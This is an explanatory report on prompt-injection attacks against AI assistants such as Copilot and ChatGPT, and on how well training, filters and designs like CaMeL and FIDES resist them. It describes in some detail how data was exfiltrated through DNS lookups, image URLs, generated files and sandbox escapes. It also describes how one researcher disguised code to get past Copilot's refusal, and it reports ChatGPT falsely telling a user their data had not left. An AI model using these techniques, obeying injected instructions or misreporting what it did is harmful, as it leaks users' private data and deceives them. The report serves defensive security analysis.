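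The same trick could make an assistant reveal a four-digit price limit in four steps, if each page had ten links, one for each digit. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and fixed it by stopping the tool from following links inside pages it has fetched.

### Ways out of the sandbox

Assistants also run code, and code can send data without displaying anything. ChatGPT's sandbox blocked ordinary internet connections but still allowed DNS lookups, which translate names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use.

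Check Point Research reported in March 2026 that these domain name lookups could carry data out of the sandbox. A lookup passes from server to server until it reaches the one responsible for the domain. If an attacker owns the domain, code in the sandbox can add a piece of private data to the front of the domain name and look up the combined name. The attacker's server then receives the data in the lookup, and its reply can contain a command for the sandbox.

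Each DNS lookup can carry only a little text, but a series of them can carry a whole document. A domain name can have at most 253 characters, which leaves room for about 140 characters of ordinary text after encoding. A list of 100 part numbers and prices would take around ten lookups, and a 30,000-token quotation about 850.

In the demonstration, a user uploaded laboratory results to a custom GPT that posed as a personal doctor. The attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment. ChatGPT showed no warning or request for approval. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, it answered that the file was only in a secure internal location. Check Point explains that the model worked on the assumption that the sandbox couldn't send anything out, so it did not treat the lookups as an external transfer.

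An attacker doesn't need the whole document, because the model can pick out the valuable part first. A supplier would want the eleven lines from the buyer's conversation that the assistant had marked as too expensive. Check Point's attack began with a prompt the victim had pasted in or a malicious custom GPT, not with a supplier's file alone. OpenAI said it had already identified the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026.

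*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot by Rubrik Zero Labs, the research team of the data security company Rubrik. The ChatMate attack starts when a victim asks Copilot a question about a document containing hidden instructions, which make Copilot run code in its sandbox. Copilot refused code that openly inspected the sandbox, so Lahav disguised the code as compressed data for a speed test. In rare cases, Copilot unpacked the data without running it, examined it and declined.

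Lahav's code then gained full control inside the sandbox and broke out onto the machine hosting it. From there it opened a two-way channel that let the attacker type a prompt into the victim's Copilot, read the complete answer and decide what to ask next.

A live channel is far more useful to an attacker than a fixed instruction in a file. A supplier who hides an instruction in a quotation has to guess what the useful documents are called. With a live channel, the supplier could first ask which negotiations are under way, then ask for the price limits in the most interesting one.

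*AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Villamil, 2026) reports that Rubrik found the flaw (CVE-2026-32193, severity 8.8 out of 10) in February 2026 and Microsoft patched it by mid-March. Joe Hladik, who heads the Rubrik team, said it could have given an attacker control over hundreds, thousands or many more files, depending on how much the company stored. The published demonstration shows an attacker reading one victim's data through Copilot, one prompt at a time.

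Another flaw that summer affected Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out longer tasks with the user's Microsoft permissions. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a user who installs a "skill" found online, a package of instructions and scripts for a particular job, and asks the agent to check a contract against a proposal. One script produces a proper consistency report but also contacts the attacker's server for commands. Pressing the stop button ended the agent's turn, but the script kept running in the background. PromptArmor reported the flaw on June 24, and Microsoft had mitigated it by August 19.

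These sandboxes run in the provider's data centre, so their traffic does not pass through the customer's firewall. Even a company that carefully monitors its own network would not have seen it.

### Messages the assistant may send by itself

An assistant can also leak data while doing only what its settings permit. In May 2026, PromptArmor published an attack of this kind on Copilot Cowork. According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. But it did not ask when the recipient was the user, and the user had no setting to change this.

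The exception looks harmless, because the user can already read everything the assistant can. But a message can contain an image from an outside site, and Outlook or Teams loads that image when the user opens the message. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* combines this with another ordinary feature, a download link that opens a file without a login:

1. The user uploads a skill file that contains hidden instructions and asks Cowork for a summary of the week's work.
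2. Cowork finds the documents the user has worked on and obtains a download link for each.
3. It posts a summary to the user in Teams. The message includes images whose addresses contain the links.
4. The user opens Teams, which requests the images and so gives the links to the attacker.
5. The attacker downloads the files.

The image addresses carry only short links, so the limit of about 2,000 characters no longer protects a large file. The user could expand the record of Cowork's actions, but it never showed the message's content. If the user had scheduled the weekly summary to run automatically, the theft could have repeated every week.

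The hidden instructions took up five of the skill file's 81 lines, and the attack worked in all five trials. With so few trials, the true success rate is uncertain. Even if it were only 55%, five successes in a row would happen about one time in 20. The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, searched more thoroughly and so leaked more documents than the automatic setting, which chose between Opus 4.7 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6.

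PromptArmor presented the attack as a risk in the product's design and named no patch. It advised administrators to block downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, which prevents Cowork from obtaining the links. The block also stops employees from opening those files in Word or Excel, a serious drawback for a purchasing department that relies on spreadsheets.

### ReLeak: three more ways out of Copilot

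*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on December 3, 2026, describes three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. It comes from the team behind EchoLeak, now part of the network security company Cato Networks. Each attack began with an email that the victim did not have to open. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions.

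| Way out | What happened | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter (CVE-2026-78501) | Code in the sandbox sent data directly to an outside server | September 17 |
| Generated files (CVE-2026-124132) | Copilot saved a document containing a link with private data in it, and Microsoft's servers sent the data out while processing the file | November 11 |
| Images (CVE-2026-124115) | The browser loaded an image through Bing, whose servers passed the data to the attacker | November 15 |

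The attack through generated files is unusual because the data left after the conversation was over. In the tests reported in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), Microsoft's servers sent the data out one to eight minutes later, even if nobody had opened the document. Closing the chat or switching off the computer would not have stopped this.

The attack through the code interpreter contradicted Microsoft's statement in its documentation that the sandbox had no network traffic in either direction. Microsoft first rated the flaw's severity 7.4 out of 10, then raised it to 8.6. The same interpreter is available to custom agents that companies build with Microsoft's tools, but Antipov found no confirmation that the flaw affected those agents.

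Cato reported the three flaws between July 29 and August 20, so Microsoft took four to seven weeks to fix the code interpreter and 12 to 16 weeks to fix the image route. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft made all the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

### What repeated patching shows

Microsoft has closed one route after another, but the attacks still start the same way. Copilot retrieves text written by an outsider, mistakes it for a legitimate instruction and acts on it with the user's access. Microsoft's defences against injected prompts stopped none of the three ReLeak chains. Faisal quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" in the year and a half since EchoLeak.

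In EchoLeak, a trusted Microsoft service fetched an address for the attacker, and in ReLeak, Bing did the same. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an earlier attack that also used Bing but required a click on a link. This suggests that Microsoft had fixed particular routes without finding every trusted service that could forward a request.

New features add routes through which data can leave. Copilot, for example, could leak data through a generated spreadsheet only after it gained the ability to create one. If, for illustration, each route independently had a 10% chance of containing an unfixed flaw, an assistant with three routes would have a 27% chance of at least one such flaw (1 − 0.9³), and an assistant with ten routes would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The overall risk grows with the number of routes unless the provider makes each route safer as it adds more.

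The patches still help, because a fix on the provider's servers protects every customer at once, including those who never read security news. An attacker who copied EchoLeak from the published article would have failed because the flaw had already been patched. The number of published attacks also depends on how many researchers are looking for them, and Copilot attracts many. In August 2026 another security company, Varonis, disclosed a further leak that Microsoft had patched, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*.

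A better measure would be how much work each new attack takes. Nobody has published this, but Cato reported all three ReLeak flaws within 22 days, which does not suggest they were scarce. AI agents did part of the work by generating test cases, analysing Copilot's refusals and adjusting the next attempt. Attackers can use agents the same way, so finding a new route is probably getting easier for them too.

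### How far demonstrations stand in for real theft

A demonstration proves that a route exists, but it is much weaker evidence of how often anyone has used it. Researchers usually attack their own test accounts, where they choose the secret, the victim's question and the other documents the assistant can search. In a real attack, the search has to pick out the attacker's email from thousands of others, and the victim may not ask a suitable question for weeks. But a real attacker can email every employee in a company and needs only one of them to ask a suitable question.

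Records of AI incidents can blur the difference between demonstrations and real thefts. *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025), a partly AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes ChatGPT as having been "exploited to cause harm" in the AgentFlayer attack. Zenity Labs staged that attack as a demonstration. Anyone who counts such entries as real thefts will overestimate the harm so far.

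According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers. Cato said it knew of no victims of ReLeak and no real attacks using it. Microsoft's statement is stronger because Microsoft can search its own servers' logs for requests that match the attack, while Cato can't see other companies' accounts. But Microsoft has an interest in reporting that no customers were affected, and outsiders can't repeat the search.

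Victims would rarely notice. In EchoLeak, the victim's computer contacted only Microsoft Teams, which it probably already did hundreds of times a day. In ReLeak, the generated file leaked from Microsoft's servers without involving the victim's computer. If a company's price limits reached a supplier this way, the company might see only that the supplier's next offer came in just under each limit, and assume the supplier had guessed well.

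There is some reason to think thieves would use such a route. When Dragos planted fake credentials in prompts to AI services, strangers tried them, although those prompts had leaked through the services and their resellers rather than through injected instructions. Criminals may still prefer a fake login page, which is simpler and also works against companies that don't use an assistant. But a supplier bidding for one contract already has a legitimate reason to send the buyer a file.

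## How well training and filters stop injected instructions

Providers train models to ignore instructions injected into files, and they run filters that look for such instructions before the model acts on them. These defences stop most of the attacks their developers tried, but they do much worse against someone who keeps rewriting an attack until it works.

### Marking the text that came from a file

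Some methods leave the model unchanged and alter only its context. Microsoft uses one called Spotlighting to set untrusted text apart, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. When the buyer uploads a quotation, the software can put markers around the supplier's text or insert an unusual character between its words. It also tells the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text. A related method, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the buyer's request after the quotation so the supplier's text isn't the last thing in the context.

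Both methods take little effort and work with any model. But the rule about the markers is only text, so the model can fail to follow it, just as it can fail to follow the buyer's instructions.

### Training the model to ignore commands in data

StruQ, a defense that Sizhe Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, reserves special tokens to separate the user's request from the data. Software deletes those tokens from the uploaded file so that a supplier, for example, can't fake a boundary in a quotation. The developers then train the model on examples in which the data contains a command and the correct answer doesn't follow it. If the quotation contains the command "rank this offer first", the trained model should still compare the prices as usual.

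SecAlign, a later method, uses two answers to each example, one that does what the user asked and one that obeys the injected command. Training increases

log p(answer to the user) − log p(answer to the injected command),

where p is the probability the model assigns to each answer. The model therefore learns what to avoid as well as what to do.

The instruction hierarchy, which Eric Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024, ranks the provider's system instructions first, then the user's request, then files and tool results. Training uses examples in which these sources conflict and rewards the model for obeying the higher-ranked one. If the buyer asks for the cheapest offer and a quotation contains an instruction to rank it first, the model should follow the buyer's request.

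A ranking of instructions helps less when they don't conflict. Suppose the buyer asks which offer is best, and one quotation says that delivery times matter most when buying bearings. The ranking doesn't settle whether that is sound advice or an attempt to steer the comparison.

### Filters on the way in and out

A filter usually contains a classifier, a smaller model that reads a passage and scores how likely it is to be an injection. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software can block the file, remove the passage or warn the user. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless files.

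Filters can also check what the assistant is about to do. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, one filter inspects tool results before the model acts on them, and another can block a dangerous action before it runs. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both. A check on actions offers little protection against a wrong recommendation, because the assistant can give one just by writing an answer.

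A filter's quality greatly affects how many attacks it stops. In an older test of Claude's browser extension, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined many known techniques. The attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 alone. The original safeguards reduced that only to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

### What happened when attackers adapted

Developers often test a defence on a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker who fails can change the wording and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who did this. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection, and two were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its own rules.

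The researchers used automated attackers that improved their text after seeing how well earlier versions had worked. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The table gives the results of the automated attacks on the ten injection defences.

| Defence | Method | Result after attackers adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% success |
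| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Success in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | Above 90% |
| Model Armor (Google) | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the file disrupts a secret test task | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
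| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and compares the actions | 95% |

The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences. Fixed attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. The two jailbreak defences did no better than the rest, with attacks succeeding 96% to 100% of the time. In the competition, people beat all 40 challenges.

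The researchers tested the defences on different tasks, so the results don't show which is best. The results do suggest that a low score on a fixed collection of attacks is weak evidence of how well a defence will resist a determined attacker. Training on known attacks mainly teaches a model to resist those attacks and close variations of them.

One reasonable objection to these tests is that the attackers had large computing budgets and many tries, and those attacking the classifiers could see the score each attempt received. A supplier who sends a quotation containing injected instructions sees no score, doesn't know what the buyer will ask, and may never learn whether the attack worked. Anthropic makes this point about its own adaptive tests, arguing that real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

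But an attacker can succeed without knowing much about the defence. Against MELON, the automated attack succeeded 76% of the time before the researchers gave it any information about the defence. A supplier can also buy a subscription to the same assistant and practise on invented quotations, with no risk that the buyer will notice. The rates above 90% therefore don't reliably predict how many malicious files will succeed, but they are a good reason not to rely on a filter when one success would do serious harm.

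Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages were crude, and a classifier should catch many of them.

### Success rates for models released in 2026

Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try to inject instructions into leading models. It builds a benchmark from the attacks that worked on several models. The 2026 version has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, in which the attacker tries to steal data, destroy files, take over a system or move money. The attacks don't adapt to the model being tested. Anthropic reported results on the benchmark in September 2026, along with tests by an automated attacker called Shade.

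Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 programming tasks using earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer models with 200 attempts per task, so Shade could adapt to the tasks but not to the newest models. The figures for these tests are the share of all attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning switched on.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Fixed attacks | 1 | 0.1% |
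| Claude Fable 5.1 | Fixed attacks | 15 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Fixed attacks | 1 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Fixed attacks | 15 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Fixed attacks | 15 | 9.2% |
| Most other companies' models | Fixed attacks | 15 | 24% to 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Shade | 200 per task | 9.26% of attempts; 2.05% with filters |
| Claude Opus 5 | Shade | 200 per task | 2.68%; 0.39% with filters |
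| Claude Sonnet 5 | Shade | 200 per task | 0.3%; 0.09% with filters |

Fable 5.1 did best on the fixed attacks and worst of these three against Shade, so a company can't pick the safest model from one test's results. On programming tasks in the fixed benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against it only 0.3% of the time. The tasks in the two tests differ, but the gap again suggests that attacks prepared for a particular task are much more dangerous than a general collection.

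The comparison with other companies' models is slightly uneven. Gray Swan tested Claude without its injection filters, while the other models may have had some. But about 23% of Fable 5.1's trials went to an older model, Opus 4.8, because a separate safety filter redirected them. Attacks succeeded about as often in those trials.

Benchmark results also change when the attacks do. In July, attacks on Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September the rate was 4.8%. Anthropic's September report included 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios, which probably explains most of the difference.

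In OpenAI's own tests, malicious instructions in material that the assistant processed succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. When the instruction came from the user, an automated attacker OpenAI had trained for the purpose succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. The higher rates are the relevant ones for a company worried about suppliers' files, because uploaded files can carry malicious instructions. OpenAI's rates aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's, because the tasks and attacks are different.

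Models have improved quickly at resisting attacks while browsing the web. Anthropic reported that the attack success rate without safeguards fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5, and was 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5. The Decoder reports that with Anthropic's safeguards, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable (3 ÷ 129, at 95% confidence). Scenarios unlike those in the test could be worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

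Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that in some circumstances it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model released in October, largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, mostly when it operated a computer through the screen. The resistance of cheap models matters because companies often use them to process large numbers of documents automatically.

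None of these tests closely matches the buyer's comparison of offers. Gray Swan's tests measure harmful actions such as sending out private data, but a supplier may only want the assistant to rank its offer first. That instruction resembles ordinary sales language and requires no suspicious action, so the model and the filters may be less likely to stop it. The rates above could therefore be too low for this kind of manipulation.

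### Why a low rate per attempt may not be enough

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each injection attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100, and 95% in 300. Reducing the success rate to 0.1% lowers the chance for 100 attempts to 9.5%, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance. Anthropic described a 1% rate as a meaningful risk, according to PYMNTS.

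An attempt takes very little effort. A supplier can send a new version of a quotation each week, or a criminal can send the same file to 1,000 companies. A poisoned file in a shared folder has another chance to work each time the assistant retrieves it to answer a question.

Real attempts are rarely independent, though. The next table compares measured results with what the formula predicts from the success rate for one attempt. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder. Those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat and cover a test in which the model had to operate a computer through its screen. Both models are older and easier to attack than the current ones.

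| Model | Rate for one attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |

The formula predicts too many successes because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. When Shade attacked Fable 5.1 with filters on, 2.05% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, 200 attempts on each task would have broken about 39 of the 40 tasks. Shade broke only 18, so its successes were concentrated in the easier tasks.

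In an extreme case, an attack always works in 1% of companies and never in the rest. The average success rate is 1%, but sending the file to the same company 100 times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once. Sending it to 100 randomly chosen companies still gives a 63% chance of at least one success. Dependence between attempts on the same company protects that company more than it protects the assistant's users as a whole.

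Many companies can also suffer losses at the same time because they use the same model and filter. An injected instruction that gets past both at one company may work at hundreds of others until the provider reacts.

The formula assumes that the hundredth attempt is no better than the first, so it can understate the risk from an attacker who sees the results and improves. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the automated attacker did badly at first, found a few texts that partly worked, and then quickly refined them. Detection lowers the attacker's chances, because a buyer who catches one malicious quotation will probably stop accepting files from that supplier. A single rate doesn't reflect all these factors, so a company should ask how many attempts the test allowed, whether the attacker could learn from them, and in how many separate tasks the attacker succeeded.

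### Several layers in a retrieval chatbot

If one defence misses some attacks, another may catch them. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, combined three layers in a customer-support chatbot that searches 500 product documents:

1. A filter checks the user's question for known attack phrases and unusual meaning.
2. The software scans the passages it has retrieved and labels all text as coming from the operator, the document store or the user. An added instruction tells the model which source takes priority, much like the instruction hierarchy but without any training.
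3. Another filter checks the answer for leaked instructions, harmful content and departures from the chatbot's normal role.

The researchers tested the system on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which are all older models. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless questions that the system blocked or altered.

| Layers in use | Attack success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
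| Question filter | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Source labels and passage scan | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Answer filter | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Source labels, passage scan and answer filter | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three layers | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The three layers complement one another. About 17% of attacks would have succeeded if each layer had let through the same share in combination as it did alone, but the measured rate was lower. Together, the layers typically added only 61 milliseconds of delay.

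The 11.3% figure is weaker evidence about uploaded documents than it seems. The dataset contains 5,080 examples, but the final test used only 284 attacks, and in 184 of these the user typed the malicious instruction. The question filter can't catch an attack in a supplier's file when an honest buyer asks an ordinary question about it. Ahmed and colleagues attribute eight of the 32 successful attacks to subtle instructions in retrieved documents that the scan had missed. At least 8% of the 100 document attacks therefore succeeded, and perhaps considerably more.

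The test also used a fixed set of attacks. Many were paraphrases of one another, and the paper doesn't say whether paraphrases of the same attack appeared in both the training and the test data. If they did, the test was easier than it looks. Given Nasr and colleagues' results, the 11.3% is unlikely to hold against an attacker who can adapt.

The complete system's false-alarm rate of 4.8% is also odd. The question filter runs first and blocks or alters 5.1% of harmless questions by itself. Later layers can't undo that, so the complete system's rate should be at least 5.1%. The paper's explanation is that the second layer keeps injections away from the third, but harmless questions contain no injections. The test had 224 harmless questions, so the gap is less than one question and may be a small counting error. Either way, the result doesn't show that adding filters reduces false alarms.

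### What false alarms cost

If a company receives 10,000 supplier files a month and one contains an injection, a filter with a false-alarm rate of 4.8% would flag about 480 harmless files. Even if the filter also caught the malicious file, only about one warning in 480 would be real. Checking each warning for five minutes would take 40 hours a month, and the people checking would soon expect every warning to be false.

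Automatically blocking flagged files saves that time but stops legitimate work. A buyer who can't get the company's assistant to read an urgent quotation may upload it to a personal account, where the company has less control over the file. Removing only the suspicious passage can be worse if the passage is a real contract condition, because the buyer won't know that the comparison left it out.

The 4.8% false-alarm rate comes from customer-support questions, and business files could easily produce more false alarms because contracts and quotations contain many commands. A revised offer may contain "disregard our previous quotation", a confidentiality clause forbids disclosure, and a tender gives exact instructions for scoring the bids. All of these resemble injections to a classifier that examines only the wording. In the *CrackedPDFs* study, a detector that also examined file structure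 still flagged 4% of harmless synthetic PDFs.

Setting a higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it would also let through more attacks written in a businesslike style. Many of the texts that beat the classifiers in Nasr and colleagues' tests looked like routine workplace notes. The researchers concluded that the classifiers couldn't have caught them without flagging many more harmless texts.

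A company can estimate a filter's false alarm rate before putting it into use by running it in the background on 1,000 old supplier files that it has good reason to think are harmless, and counting the warnings. If the true rate is about 5%, the estimate will usually be within 1.4 percentage points of it. The files should include tenders, revised quotations and contracts in every language the company uses, since a filter that works well on English invoices may do badly on other files.

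## How system design limits what a deceived assistant can do

Training and filters don't stop every injected instruction, so a company also needs ordinary software to enforce limits that hold even after a file has deceived the model. For example, a mail program can block messages to any address that isn't on a company list. Instructions injected through a file can't change that limit, because the mail program never reads the file.

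### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, attaches labels to data and checks them before each action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI assistants, using one kind of label to record whether data comes from a trusted source and another to list who may read it.

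Anything computed from several inputs inherits the strictest labels among them. It counts as trusted only if every input is trusted, and its permitted readers are the people who may read all the inputs:

readers(result) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2)

The buyer's comparison might have these labels:

| Data | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's request | Yes | Purchasing department |
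| Price limits | Yes | Purchasing department |
| Supplier's quotation | No | Purchasing department, supplier |
| Comparison of the two | No | Purchasing department |

Software then allows a consequential action, such as sending mail or changing a file, only if it comes from a trusted source. It allows information to go only to people on that information's list of readers.

The assistant can therefore show the comparison to the buyer. If a hidden request in the quotation tells the assistant to mail the limits to an address in the quotation, both rules block the message, because the address and the request came from untrusted text and the supplier isn't a permitted reader of the limits.

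These rules also block useful work if they are applied simply. Nobody can reliably tell which part of the context led a model to write a given sentence, so the software has to give the model's output the strictest labels in the context. Once the model has read the quotation, the software treats every action the model proposes as untrusted, even sending the comparison to the purchasing manager as the buyer asked.

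### A reader without tools

In 2023, Willison proposed a way round this called the dual-LLM pattern, which divides the work between two models. A planner chooses the actions but never receives outside text, which is processed by a reader that has no tools. The planner can have the software insert the reader's summary into a message without receiving the summary. A malicious quotation can make the reader return a wrong value, but it can't make the reader send an email, because the reader has no mail tool.

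The pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values used in them. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan that reads a chat channel, gets Bob's email address from the reader and sends a message there. Anyone who can post in the channel could supply their own address instead of Bob's. The plan would still run as written, but the message would go to the attacker.

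### CaMeL: a plan written before anyone opens the file

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the two models with labels. On Nikolaou and colleagues' description, it would handle the buyer's comparison as follows:

1. The planner sees the buyer's request and a description of the tools, but no files. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
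2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and opens the files.
3. The reader extracts part numbers and prices from the quotation in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and passes the labels on to anything computed from it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written for that tool examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

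An instruction in the quotation can't add a step, because the planner has already finished the program. The quotation can still influence which planned steps run. If the program places an order whenever the lowest offer is below the limit, a false price can trigger the order. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The paper adapts CaMeL to assistants that operate a computer through its screen. A fake cookie notice could make such an assistant click on an attacker's advertisement.

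Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings, with hidden instructions planted in the data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with two newer models. With the policies off, CaMeL completed 69% of tasks when there was no attack, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. With the policies on, none of 588 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 37.5% of the tasks.

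Separating the planner from the reader therefore provided most of the protection, and the policies stopped the few remaining attacks but made the assistant much less useful. The size of that loss is uncertain because, with only 16 tasks, the 37.5% figure has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points either way. The near-perfect security scores also overstate how much the labels protect, because in about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that a normal plan for the task would never contain.

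The separation failed when the planner was asked to follow a file's instructions exactly. The planner wrote a program with a command for every tool, and the file's text determined which commands ran. This gave control back to whoever had written the file. Two of the five successful attacks worked this way.

Policies block many banking tasks because the amount and the recipient come from a file. A purchasing department would have the same problem with invoices, which are untrusted documents that name the payee. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planner can specify in advance that a particular piece of outside data may be treated as trusted. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, and across three models only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with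 a different bill.

### Where the labels can fail

Labels protect data only while the software tracks them correctly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer piece of text. They also found that if a program changes a variable only when a secret meets some condition, CaMeL marks the variable as secret only in runs where the change happens. In other runs the variable stays public, although its unchanged value also reveals something about the secret. A supplier can't write the planner's program, so this gap is harder to exploit than a hidden instruction, but it shows that a benchmark score doesn't prove a system is secure. Garby and colleagues' own interpreter has computer-checked proofs that rule out this class of error.

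Labels can also disappear when one assistant passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to also send the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never showed this text to its own planner, but it put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

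Such failures were rare in a wider test. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% when agents passed instructions and outside data to each other separately. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

### FIDES: hiding text from the planner

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, lets the planner decide one step at a time instead of writing a complete program first. If a file has stricter labels than the conversation, FIDES stores its text and gives the planner only a name for it. The planner can pass that name to a tool, or have an isolated reader answer a question about the text and store the answer under another name. FIDES checks the labels before each action. For instance, it can require a trusted choice of recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message body.

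When the planner needs an answer before it can choose the next step, FIDES can limit the reader to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. A choice among four suppliers carries only two bits of information (log₂ 4), which is too little to contain an instruction. But a dishonest supplier can still get what it wants if it tricks the reader into choosing its name.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without these restricted answers. In these tests, 152 injections succeeded against an unprotected assistant, but none succeeded against one with label checks, whether or not the system also hid text from the planner. Hiding text mainly affected how many tasks the assistant could still complete. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

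| Setting | No protection | Label checks alone | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

On average, FIDES completed 50% of the tasks and the unprotected assistant completed 84%. Some of the loss occurred because GPT-4o mishandled the names of hidden values. Using o1, a stronger model at the time, raised the completion rate for travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Other losses will remain with any model, because the policies are meant to forbid those tasks. Many banking tasks, for example, require the assistant to follow instructions in a file.

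The test also made labelling easier than it would be in practice. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, which guaranteed that the labels were correct. A company has to decide for itself whether to trust data such as a spreadsheet that an employee copied from a supplier's email. If it chooses the wrong label, the software will still enforce it.

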